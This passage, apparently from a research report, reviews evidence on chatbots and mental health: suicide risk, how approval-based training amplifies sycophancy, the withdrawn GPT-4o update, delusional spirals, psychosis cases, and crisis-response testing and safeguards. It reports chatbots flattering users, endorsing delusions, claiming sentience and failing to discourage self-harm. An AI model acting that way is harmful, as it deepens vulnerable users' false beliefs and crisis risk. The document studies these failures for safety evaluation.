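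Such a study would need the provider's records. Providers know when a user first mentioned suicide, what the chatbot replied, which model and instructions it was using, and whether the user came back. They may also know whether a referral led to anything. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a banner that offers helplines to Claude users who may be at risk, and the company can count how many people open it much more easily than any outsider could.

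A chatbot provider usually can't tell whether someone who stops writing has recovered, switched to another app or died. Hospitals and death registries have that information, but their records rarely mention the chatbot. McBain and colleagues found that 63% of the young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody. A study of medical records would therefore wrongly count many users as non-users, unless researchers could link those records to the provider's logs.

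If coroners obtained the chat logs of people who had died, researchers could do a smaller study comparing each person's last week of conversations with their earlier weeks, and with the conversations of living users of similar age and health. The comparison with living users matters most, because a disturbing reply that appears before many deaths might appear just as often in living users' logs.

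## Evidence on delusions, emotional reliance and benefit

Suicide is too rare for most trials to measure. False beliefs and attachment to a chatbot usually build up over weeks of conversation, so researchers can follow them in chat logs and, within limits, study them in experiments. Researchers can also test whether a chatbot relieves depression or anxiety.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

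Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two replies, many times over. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores any reply. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

Suppose a user writes that his neighbours are signalling to him with their porch light. The chatbot could agree that the pattern is striking or suggest that the light has a faulty sensor. If the people comparing such replies tend to choose the agreeable one even when it is wrong, the reward model learns to score agreement itself highly. Training the chatbot with that reward model then makes it agree more often, including on subjects that nobody rated.

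Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In an idealised version of the training, each reply's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the reply's score, and β is how strongly the training favours high scores. Suppose the model originally agreed with the man 30% of the time, and agreeing replies score one point more than the others. It would then agree 54% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, the same values of β would raise that to about 3% and 7%.

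A mild preference among raters for agreement can therefore make a model agree much more often where it was initially uncertain. The effect may be especially strong for private beliefs, because a model's training text includes plenty about the moon landings but nothing about this man's neighbours. Agreement can increase even if agreeing replies score lower on average, because intensive training gives most weight to the few highest-scoring replies.

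Shapira and colleagues' experiments found that reward models often gave higher scores to agreement, and that this bias predicted which way the chatbot's behaviour would shift. They propose deducting just enough points from replies that agree with a false belief to stop agreement from rising during training. But the developer would have to know which beliefs are false, which is easy for arithmetic but much harder for a claim about something in a user's home, such as a porch light.

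Sycophancy is also common in finished products. Peart and colleagues cite a comparison in which 11 widely used models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

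The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also included more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The checks before release missed the problem. Automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released it anyway. OpenAI had relied partly on user approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so a fault that users enjoyed could pass both stages.

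On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch.

The faulty version was in full use for only about three days, so it can't explain most of the delusions that people have since reported. Of the 185 accounts of harm that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 86 gave a start date for the harm, mostly between April and September 2025. They note that ChatGPT also gained memory across chats that April, though the number of people using chatbots was growing too. People may also be more likely to report recent events, and the survey opened in August 2025.

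### How a long conversation builds up a false belief

The man mentions the porch light, and the chatbot agrees that the pattern is odd. Both messages are now part of the text the model uses to predict what comes next, and a reply that fits the earlier one is more likely than a sudden change of direction. He asks what the signals could mean. The chatbot suggests a code, he stays up timing the flashes, and the next day he returns with a list. If the product has memory, it may have stored a note that he is investigating his neighbours' signals, in which case a new chat starts with the belief already in its context.

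*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines the logs of 19 people. One of them asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another, doing by hand what a memory feature does automatically. Across all 19 people, more than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained some marker of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

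The belief might still have grown without the chatbot. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this possibility on 390,447 messages from 19 people. They could not ethically assign anyone to a chatbot that encourages delusions, so they asked whether a chatbot's delusional messages helped to predict the user's later ones. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the data far better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user (likelihood-ratio statistic 2,988, three degrees of freedom).

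Users tended to introduce a delusion, which chatbots then tended to keep going. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and halved in about 0.8 turns. The chatbot's influence on its own later replies lasted much longer, with a half-life of 2.5 turns, and on average it roughly tripled the odds of another delusional reply.

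Mehta and colleagues describe this only as statistical dependence, because something outside the model could still affect both the user's and the chatbot's messages. A night without sleep, for example, might make a user's messages stranger for hours. The software that labelled messages as endorsing a delusion was also imperfect, and about a third of the user messages it marked did not match the majority judgement of three human raters. It is unclear what the chatbot should have written instead, since directly contradicting a delusion often fails too.

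The effect of conversation length is easier to test, because researchers can replay the same messages with more or less of the earlier conversation included. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with passages from 18 people's logs. When 350 earlier messages were added, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Adding 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour in the model's replies by about four percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for how often earlier replies had contained it. This evidence is experimental, but it measures the model's behaviour and not the user's beliefs.

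Much of this research depends on one support group, the Human Line Project. It collected Morrin and colleagues' 185 accounts and supplied many of the chat logs in the other studies, which share nearly all their participants. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if their samples were independent.

### What later models changed

*DelusionEval* also compares models. Moore and colleagues stopped at each user message in a passage and had a different model write the next reply, which another model then scored. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, in 50% of the relevant replies, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4, a 2026 model. GPT-5.4 also discouraged self-harm or violence in 63% of the relevant replies, up from 25% in the original conversations.

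Newer models did not always do better. GPT-4 Turbo, which came before GPT-4o, scored 32% for delusional behaviour, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64%, more than the smaller Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced about twice as much relationship-building language as Claude Haiku 4.5. The real products may also do worse than the tested models, because the test left out memory and the providers' instructions.

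In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 messages from an isolated, sleepless man whose suspicions about technology slowly turn into psychosis, and sent one a day to each of 15 models. Four trained raters judged when each model began to treat the situation as a possible mental health problem. GPT-4o did so on day 22, GPT-5.1 Thinking on day 14, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7, and the three Claude 4.5 models between days 3 and 6. Four models never did, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

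Recognising the problem did not always lead to useful advice. Neither version of GPT-5.1 ever suggested that the man take a break from the chatbot, whereas the Claude 4.5 models did so on 23 to 28 of the 30 days. Sterna and colleagues think Claude Haiku 4.5 started too early, on day three, when the man had described only mild oddities. A real user who was merely stressed might find the suggestion insulting and switch to a more agreeable product. Each model had only one conversation, and the man's messages stayed the same whatever the reply, so the test can't show whether this advice would have worked.

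Peart and colleagues report that, in OpenAI's own tests, compliance with the company's rules for responding to delusions, psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 93% with changes to GPT-5. The outside tests also found improvement, but they give less reason to think that the problem has almost gone. They also did not include newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.

### Clinical evidence on psychosis and mania

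Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions and hallucinations. Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, often with very little sleep and sometimes with psychosis. "AI psychosis" is a popular label, not an established diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses "AI-associated psychosis" instead, because nobody has established that chatbots are the cause. It also notes that OpenAI's estimate of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania can't separate psychosis in general from delusions connected with AI.

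Medical records avoid one weakness of the support group's accounts, because clinicians wrote the records for other reasons. Researchers at Aarhus University searched the September 2022 to June 2025 records of 53,974 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients. Eleven of the 38 cases mainly involved delusions, six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for company or to understand their illness.

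The 38 patients are only 0.07% of the total, but clinicians had not routinely asked about chatbots, so the true share could be much higher. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, thinks the evidence justifies a warning, and in Aarhus University's *New research* he urges caution about chatbots for people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a similarly serious condition. This is sensible medical advice, though the notes can't show how these patients would have fared without a chatbot.

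The best newer study is Bergson, Vassall and colleagues' *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026). They searched notes on 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. Among patients with a psychotic disorder, they found 28 whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their psychosis. They classified the chatbot's role in each case:

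| Role of the chatbot | Patients |
|---|---|
| Amplifier: it validated distorted ideas and worsened existing symptoms | 18 |
| Object: it became the focus of the delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst: new symptoms began in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Co-author: it developed a harmful story with the patient | 0 |
| None of these | 1 |

The absence of co-authors is odd, because the chat logs show users and chatbots making up stories together. The reason may be that doctors' notes rarely include transcripts.

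Seventeen of the 28 patients were having a first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients who had used AI harmlessly. Bergson and colleagues suggest that the early phase of psychosis may be a particularly vulnerable time. Another explanation may be that doctors ask more questions at a first episode and so hear more about chatbots. A first episode does not mean that the patient had previously been well. Of the 28 patients, 24 had a history of outpatient treatment and 25 had taken psychiatric medication.

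Bergson and colleagues consider their rate, 0.013% of mental health patients, consistent with OpenAI's figures. The similarity means little, because their rate covers patients over more than three years while OpenAI's figures cover users in a single week.

Individual cases show how hard it is to isolate the chatbot's role. *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman whose chatbot told her she was not crazy and encouraged her delusions. She was also short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication. The psychosis returned three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotics and restarted the stimulants while still using chatbots intensively. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, report on a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted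 medical advice. As the title indicates, they attribute the episode to substances.

### Whether chatbots cause psychosis, worsen it or appear in it

Chatbots appear in the content of delusions, but an AI theme is poor evidence that a chatbot did any harm. Bergson and colleagues found another 28 patients whose delusions involved AI but who had no record of using a chatbot. People have long had delusions about new technology. A psychiatric paper from 1919 described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them.

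There is better evidence that chatbots can worsen psychosis. In half of the 102 accounts of delusions that Morrin and colleagues analysed, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs, and clinicians at Vanderbilt recorded a similar pattern. Training on approval is a plausible mechanism, and Mehta and colleagues' analysis suggests that the chatbot's replies affect what users write next. But mania can make people talk all night, so intensive use may be an early symptom as well as a cause. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist who helped document the case of the reassured woman, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. His team and Stanford researchers plan to look for an answer in patients' chat logs.

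Very little evidence shows that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. The three catalyst cases at Vanderbilt come closest, but a records search can't rule out earlier illness that nobody had noticed. Roughly 25 in every 100,000 people develop a first psychotic disorder in a given year. At that rate, about 300,000 of OpenAI's 1.2 billion users would develop one each year even if its products had no effect, and many would have discussed their new beliefs with a chatbot.

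The recent review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that existing reports can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Another, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found only seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual. The Vanderbilt study is newer, but it doesn't settle whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis either.

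### Trials on loneliness and reliance

Researchers can ethically run trials on reliance, because a few weeks with an ordinary chatbot are unlikely to seriously harm most people. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each participant a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended).

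The best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more each day reported greater loneliness and less socialising. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the voice and the type of conversation. Participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT for a month makes people lonelier than not using it.

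The differences between randomised groups were less striking. Voice at first seemed to leave users less lonely and dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, though they tended to reduce dependence. These results give a provider little safety reason to prefer either text or voice.

The chatbot's manner seems to matter more. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted how strongly models sought a relationship with the user and tested them in randomised trials with 3,532 people. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less, yet showed growing signs of attachment and more interest in future AI companionship. A month of extensive use had no discernible benefit for their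 psychological and social health.

Sycophancy can have a similar effect. Peart and colleagues describe a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults. Those assigned a deliberately sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Because the researchers chose the chatbot's behaviour, this result is much better evidence of cause than the link between daily use and loneliness. But people inclined to ask a chatbot for advice may still ask their friends, and three weeks may be too short for that to change.

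The evidence on more severe cases comes from weaker sources. In the 19 people's logs, conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship. Of the Reddit posts that Zhu and colleagues classified, 176 were mainly about addiction, dependence or displaced relationships, and another 153 were about relapse, recovery or support. Some users therefore feel they have tried and failed to stop using chatbots, but these posts are self-selected and can't show how many do.

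Surveys such as Gallup's link loneliness with AI friendship, but either could lead to the other. The study of Chinese adolescents suggests that distress often comes first. The trials and surveys are compatible, because lonely people may seek out chatbots and some designs may then make them more attached. Nobody has yet followed users for long enough to learn how often that attachment replaces human company.

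### Trials of therapeutic benefit

The strongest evidence that a generative chatbot can help comes from a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College. Researchers assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either Therabot or a waiting list. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*, an otherwise critical article, reports that Therabot significantly reduced depressive symptoms compared with the waiting list. Participants rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients rate theirs with a human therapist.

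The effect on depression was large, with a difference between the groups of 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations. The average Therabot user did better than about four in five people on the waiting list. The effect on anxiety was nearly as large. However, people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, and they may put off other efforts to get better while they wait. The difference would probably have been smaller if Therabot had been compared with another treatment, or even with a friendly chatbot that offered no therapy.

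Many other trials have tested mental health chatbots, and *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* surveys the systematic reviews and meta-analyses that combine them. It distinguishes rule-based chatbots, which follow a decision tree, from retrieval-based and AI chatbots. A rule-based chatbot can only give replies that its designers wrote in advance, so it is unlikely to help a user elaborate a delusion. If a meta-analysis pools rule-based chatbots with generative ones, which compose each reply afresh, a good average result does not show that the generative ones are safe or effective.

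### Why these results do not carry over to ChatGPT

Therabot's developers trained it on therapeutic conversations written for the purpose, whereas general-purpose chatbots are trained to satisfy users on almost any subject, which can make them sycophantic. The Dartmouth researchers also screened out people at particularly high risk, and staff monitored the conversations so they could step in. People can use ChatGPT in the middle of a manic episode, usually with no clinician reading the conversation.

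The amount of use differs too. Therabot's users spent a little over six hours with it on average, while the logs of the 19 people who experienced delusions averaged more than 20,000 messages each, counting both sides. A trial of short, structured use can't reveal a fault that appears only after hundreds of messages.

A trial also tests one version of a product. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's character in two days, and users could have learned little about the new version from any earlier evidence that the model helped people. To rely on clinical evidence, a provider would need to repeat at least some of the tests after a major update.

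People's opinions of replies cannot replace such trials. Peart and colleagues cite controlled studies in which people rated AI replies as more empathetic than human ones, and more supportive than therapists' answers. These ratings show that people like the replies, but training a model on what raters like can also teach it to agree too much. A strong bond like the one Therabot's users reported could make people more receptive to a therapist's advice, but it could also make a false belief more convincing.

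General-purpose chatbots may still help with mental health, as many users report. But the Therabot results don't prove that they do, and the delusion cases don't prove that therapy chatbots are dangerous.

### How strong the three claims are

The best trial supports the claim of benefit, but it tested a supervised tool that few people use. Randomised trials also provide evidence that a chatbot's design can increase reliance, and they tested products much closer to the ones on sale. They mostly measured attachment over a few weeks, and it remains uncertain how often this attachment leads to isolation or distress.

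Delusions are the most serious outcome, but the studies of users are weaker for delusions than for the other outcomes. There is still fairly convincing evidence that chatbots can worsen existing symptoms, because a training mechanism, chat logs, replayed conversations and medical records all support this claim. The evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people is limited to a handful of cases, which often have other explanations.

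A provider needs stronger evidence to act on some of the three claims than on others. Testing a model for agreement with delusions takes nothing away from users, so it is worthwhile even if chatbots have only a small effect on psychosis. Preventing adults from forming relationships with chatbots would take away something many of them value, and the evidence on reliance is not yet strong enough to justify that. Advertising a general-purpose chatbot as a treatment for depression would require a trial of that chatbot.

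## How providers test chatbots and intervene in a crisis

To study how a chatbot treats people in crisis without putting anyone at risk, testers can send it messages that such a person might write and judge the replies. The simplest tests use one message at a time. In 2025, McBain and colleagues at the research institute RAND asked several models 30 hypothetical questions about suicide. The models consistently avoided answering the riskiest questions directly, but Peart and colleagues point out that the answers did not become more cautious as the questions became riskier.

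Newer models have replaced those, but testing with single questions still has a weakness because people in trouble often only hint at it. Peart and colleagues cite a test in which the model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. People hold back with doctors too. In a study of 35 consultations at British general practices, only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss.

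### How a simulated user works

A multi-turn test examines a whole conversation, so testers need a source for the user's messages. They can write a script in advance, which ensures that every chatbot receives the same messages, or they can have a second language model play the user. With a simulated user, the conversation develops more naturally, but each chatbot receives somewhat different messages.

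Liao and colleagues, most of whom work for a Singapore government agency, had a model play six characters, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow. Each character's profile described their state of mind, risk factors, way of speaking and typical reactions. The profiles drew on a Singapore study of people who had died by suicide and the warning signs before their deaths. Every character had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with a plan. The model received the profile and the conversation so far, wrote the character's next message, and continued for 20 turns.

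Another model, GPT-5.4, then scored the transcript. It rated the danger in each of the user's messages and judged whether each reply recognised it. It also checked the replies for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating a harmful belief, and seven protective ones, such as referring the user to help.

The accuracy of a score like this depends on the model that assigns it. Six experts reviewed Liao and colleagues' definitions and accepted nearly all of them, but that doesn't show that GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. Peart and colleagues checked their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, more directly by having a researcher score 80 replies by hand. The researcher's scores agreed closely with the model's (a weighted kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

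Human experts don't always agree either. In another study that Peart and colleagues cite, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because they differed on whether safety, engagement or cultural context should come first.

### Signs of distress spread across a conversation

In November 2026, Peart and colleagues published a test of whether a model responds as well to hints scattered through a conversation as to the same hints in one message. Their scripted user asks for everyday help over 21 turns, such as how to reply to a friend or what to cook with pasta and an egg. The user also mentions five worrying things, which in the depression scenarios are withdrawing from other people, trouble concentrating, poor appetite, low motivation and bad sleep. Either all five appear in the last message, or one appears in every fifth message, starting with the first. The researchers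 score the reply to the last message.

Three mental health support workers in London helped write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. Two of them decided how strong the reply to each should be, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's task aside. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations in June and July 2026.

| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs together | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
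|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |

The support workers set a demanding standard. GPT-5.5 at least suggested support in 71% of the conversations with scattered signs, and some clinicians might consider a gentle suggestion enough. But the drop between the columns doesn't depend on how strict the standard is. Grok 4.3 completely ignored the user's distress in 1% of conversations when the signs came together and in 57% when they were spread out, while the support workers' expectations hardly changed between the two.

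A test with only one message would have missed this. It might also have missed the effect of conversation length, which Peart and colleagues' result doesn't reflect because both versions of their conversation were equally long. In other research they cite, researchers inserted statements of suicidal thoughts at different points in real therapy transcripts, and models flagged them less reliably the later they appeared. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. Common Sense Media and Stanford researchers also found in 2025 that chatbots' performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations, according to Dupré in *Fundamentally Unsafe*.

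Peart and colleagues suggest that the companies' guidelines may explain some of the differences between models. OpenAI tells its models never to override what the user has asked for, whereas Anthropic asks Claude to share information the user would want even without a request. The data can't confirm this. The researchers tested the models without the memory, hidden instructions or classifiers of the finished products, so ChatGPT might do better or worse than GPT-5.5 did.

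### Companion and general-purpose chatbots in a crisis

In a study published in October 2026, Liao and colleagues compared the public versions of four general-purpose chatbots, the companion app Replika and three Character.AI personas that ran on the same model. The study included 120 conversations with each product or persona.

| Product | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
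|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even Claude Sonnet 5 produced at least one harmful behaviour in 46.7% of its conversations, though it averaged 1.4 instances per conversation, compared with 12 or more for the companion products and Grok. Companion products offered crisis referrals far less often than general-purpose chatbots (5.4% against 82.9%).

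The therapist persona had the worst score, but its gap from the best-friend persona could be due to chance. The persona seems to have affected the kind of harm more than the amount. Grok's results show that a general-purpose chatbot is not necessarily safer than a companion chatbot.

Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still behaved harmfully in most of them, so it would have passed a test that checked only for recognition. When the user had a plan, Grok's rate in the table rose from 65% to 100%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23.3% to 10.0%. Liao and colleagues caution that the judge may simply react more strongly to explicit conversations. In companion apps, substituting for professional care increased more than any other behaviour at this stage, but only four of the six experts had accepted its definition.

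The characters lived in Singapore and used some local English, which might confuse some models more than others. Two were teenagers, although Character.AI had already barred under-18s from open-ended conversations. Character.AI's results for these two presumably describe what would happen to a teenager who got past the age check.

GPT-5.5 did well in this comparison but badly in Peart and colleagues' test. ChatGPT's product safeguards may explain some of the difference, and GPT-5.5 may also handle an explicit crisis much better than a hinted one. Claude did best in both tests, even when an OpenAI model was the judge, so favouritism by the judge is unlikely to explain its lead.

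### The rating of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers and settings for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to 13- to 17-year-olds. On 7 October, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute gave the product the worst of five ratings, "unacceptable risk", and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests showed that the safeguards worked.

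The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before the launch and half after. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service. After the launch, the share of replies with any of these resources fell from 77% to 74%. The share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23% overall, and from 88% to 77% for prompts about suicide and self-harm.

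The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets a minimum of 95% for detecting clear crisis disclosures. One severe and reasonably frequent failure can determine the whole rating, however well the product does elsewhere. ChatGPT generally did not help testers harm themselves or restrict their eating, and it refused romantic and sexual role-play. Clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound.

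The scoring was also strict about what counted as a crisis resource. Encouraging the teenager to talk to a trusted adult did not count, so a reply that urged a 13-year-old to tell her mother but mentioned no hotline or medical help was a miss. The share of replies that encouraged talking to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

Before the launch, nearly every reply to the prompts that called for a resource contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint. Afterwards only 13% did. This change is less noticeable but may matter as much, because without questions ChatGPT can't find out how urgent the danger is. OpenAI may have cut the questions to make ChatGPT less engaging. The underlying model may also have changed between July and September, so the teen settings may not have caused any of these differences.

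OpenAI rejected the findings. It replied that larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18, according to Fried's *Not safe for kids* (2026). Such an increase could mean that more teenagers were using ChatGPT, unless OpenAI adjusted for that. The company also objected to how the institute had tested parental alerts and age prediction. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), but still did not give ChatGPT a good rating.

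### Training the model's replies

Training is the most basic safeguard because it affects every reply, including those in conversations that no other system flags. Developers train chatbots on examples of good responses to distress.

Good evidence shows that this training changes replies. Peart and colleagues cite Anthropic's own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. The differences between bare models in their test must also come largely from training. But a model can learn to handle the situations its developer tests and still miss others, as GPT-5.5 did when the signs were scattered. These tests also measure only what the chatbot writes, not whether it helps anyone.

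### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier is a separate program that estimates how likely a message or conversation is to show a risk. The provider chooses a threshold, and the system flags everything above it. A lower threshold flags more people who are in danger but also more people who are not.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users and 1,500 of them are at risk in a given week, the same share as in OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning or intent. Suppose also that a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

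| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one alert in eight is correct, because so few users are at risk. A novelist, a student writing about *Hamlet* or someone worried about a friend might set off a false alarm.

A provider could improve these results more by reducing false alarms than by catching more people. Perfect detection would add 75 correct alerts, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would remove nearly 9,000 false ones.

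These error rates are invented. Providers should publish real ones, because nobody can judge an alert system without them. Even products made for mental health may not publish them. Haran and colleagues found that the mental health chatbot Woebot described continuously testing the accuracy of its system for detecting concerning language but gave no statistics.

The right threshold for intervening depends on the intervention. Showing a novelist a crisis line number does little harm, so a provider can do that on weak evidence, but calling the police requires much stronger evidence.

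### Routing to a safer model

Once a classifier flags a conversation, the provider can send the next message to a model that handles such conversations better. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would route some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying.

The large differences between models suggest that routing could help, but neither Peart and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues measured its effect. A reasoning model isn't automatically safer. In the delusion test described earlier, GPT-5.1 Thinking recognised the problem a week later than GPT-5.1 Instant, though each model had only one 30-day conversation. Routing also can't help anyone the classifier misses, and scattered hints are probably hard for classifiers too.

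### Referral to a crisis line

Crisis referrals are easy to test, but they can go to the wrong people. ChatGPT for Teens offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the institute's experts thought none of them needed one. A teenager who keeps seeing irrelevant referrals may stop reading them. When prompts about depression did call for a resource, only 3% of replies named a hotline, down from 63% before the launch.

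The evidence that referrals lead to professional help is weak, as the interviews and the survey of high-risk adults described earlier suggest. Advice to contact a friend or relative looked more promising. ChatGPT's shift from hotlines towards trusted adults may therefore be less of a step backwards than the institute's score implies, except for teenagers who are unsafe at home.

### Human review

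Human reviewers can often tell a novelist from someone in danger. If they confirmed 90% of the correct alerts in the example and dismissed 90% of the wrong ones, about 1,280 correct alerts and 1,000 wrong ones would remain, so more than half would be correct. They would also dismiss alerts about roughly 140 people who were at risk.

Reviewing 11,410 alerts at five minutes each would take about 950 hours and require 24 full-time reviewers for every million users. A service with 1.2 billion users would need about 28,500 reviewers. A provider that size would probably have to raise its alert threshold or have software dismiss most of the alerts before people review them.

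OpenAI's policy is that staff "may review" flagged content, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026). AB 1988, the California bill the committee analysed, would make human review compulsory for companion chatbots. After a second credible sign of a crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a person had read the exchange. The bill had reached the state Senate by 21 May, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026).

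Waiting for a second sign should prevent some false alarms, but a novelist who writes one despairing passage will probably write another. Users in crisis would lose the conversation while they waited for a reviewer. The pause would be much easier to defend if reviewers usually responded within minutes.

Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* found that apps with licensed human professionals were safer than those without. In tests of apps designed for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. These results show that a fast human response is possible on smaller services, but not that it would work on one as large as ChatGPT or that it prevents self-harm.

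### Alerts to parents and emergency services

OpenAI can notify a parent who has linked their account to a teenager's. The institute's testers created more than a dozen linked accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly for up to an hour, but received no alerts. In longer tests, they received four. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch came within an hour.

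The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on weeks of worrying history, not on how serious a message is. OpenAI replied that most of the tests took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, so OpenAI's explanation covers only part of the result. Still, a dozen short tests can't establish how the system works. Testers could settle whether the delay mattered by repeating the conversations a day after linking the accounts.

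Sending more alerts would not necessarily be better. If a provider notified a parent about every flag in the example, seven out of eight alerts would be wrong. If more users were at risk, say 10,000 per million, about half would be wrong. A wrong alert might still start a useful conversation, but parents could also learn to ignore later alerts.

Even a correct alert can do harm. One of the institute's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and warned ChatGPT that the father would become violent if it contacted him. A provider could let the teenager choose another adult in advance, or have a trained reviewer read the conversation before notifying anyone.

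Alerts also protect only families that set them up, and a teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them.

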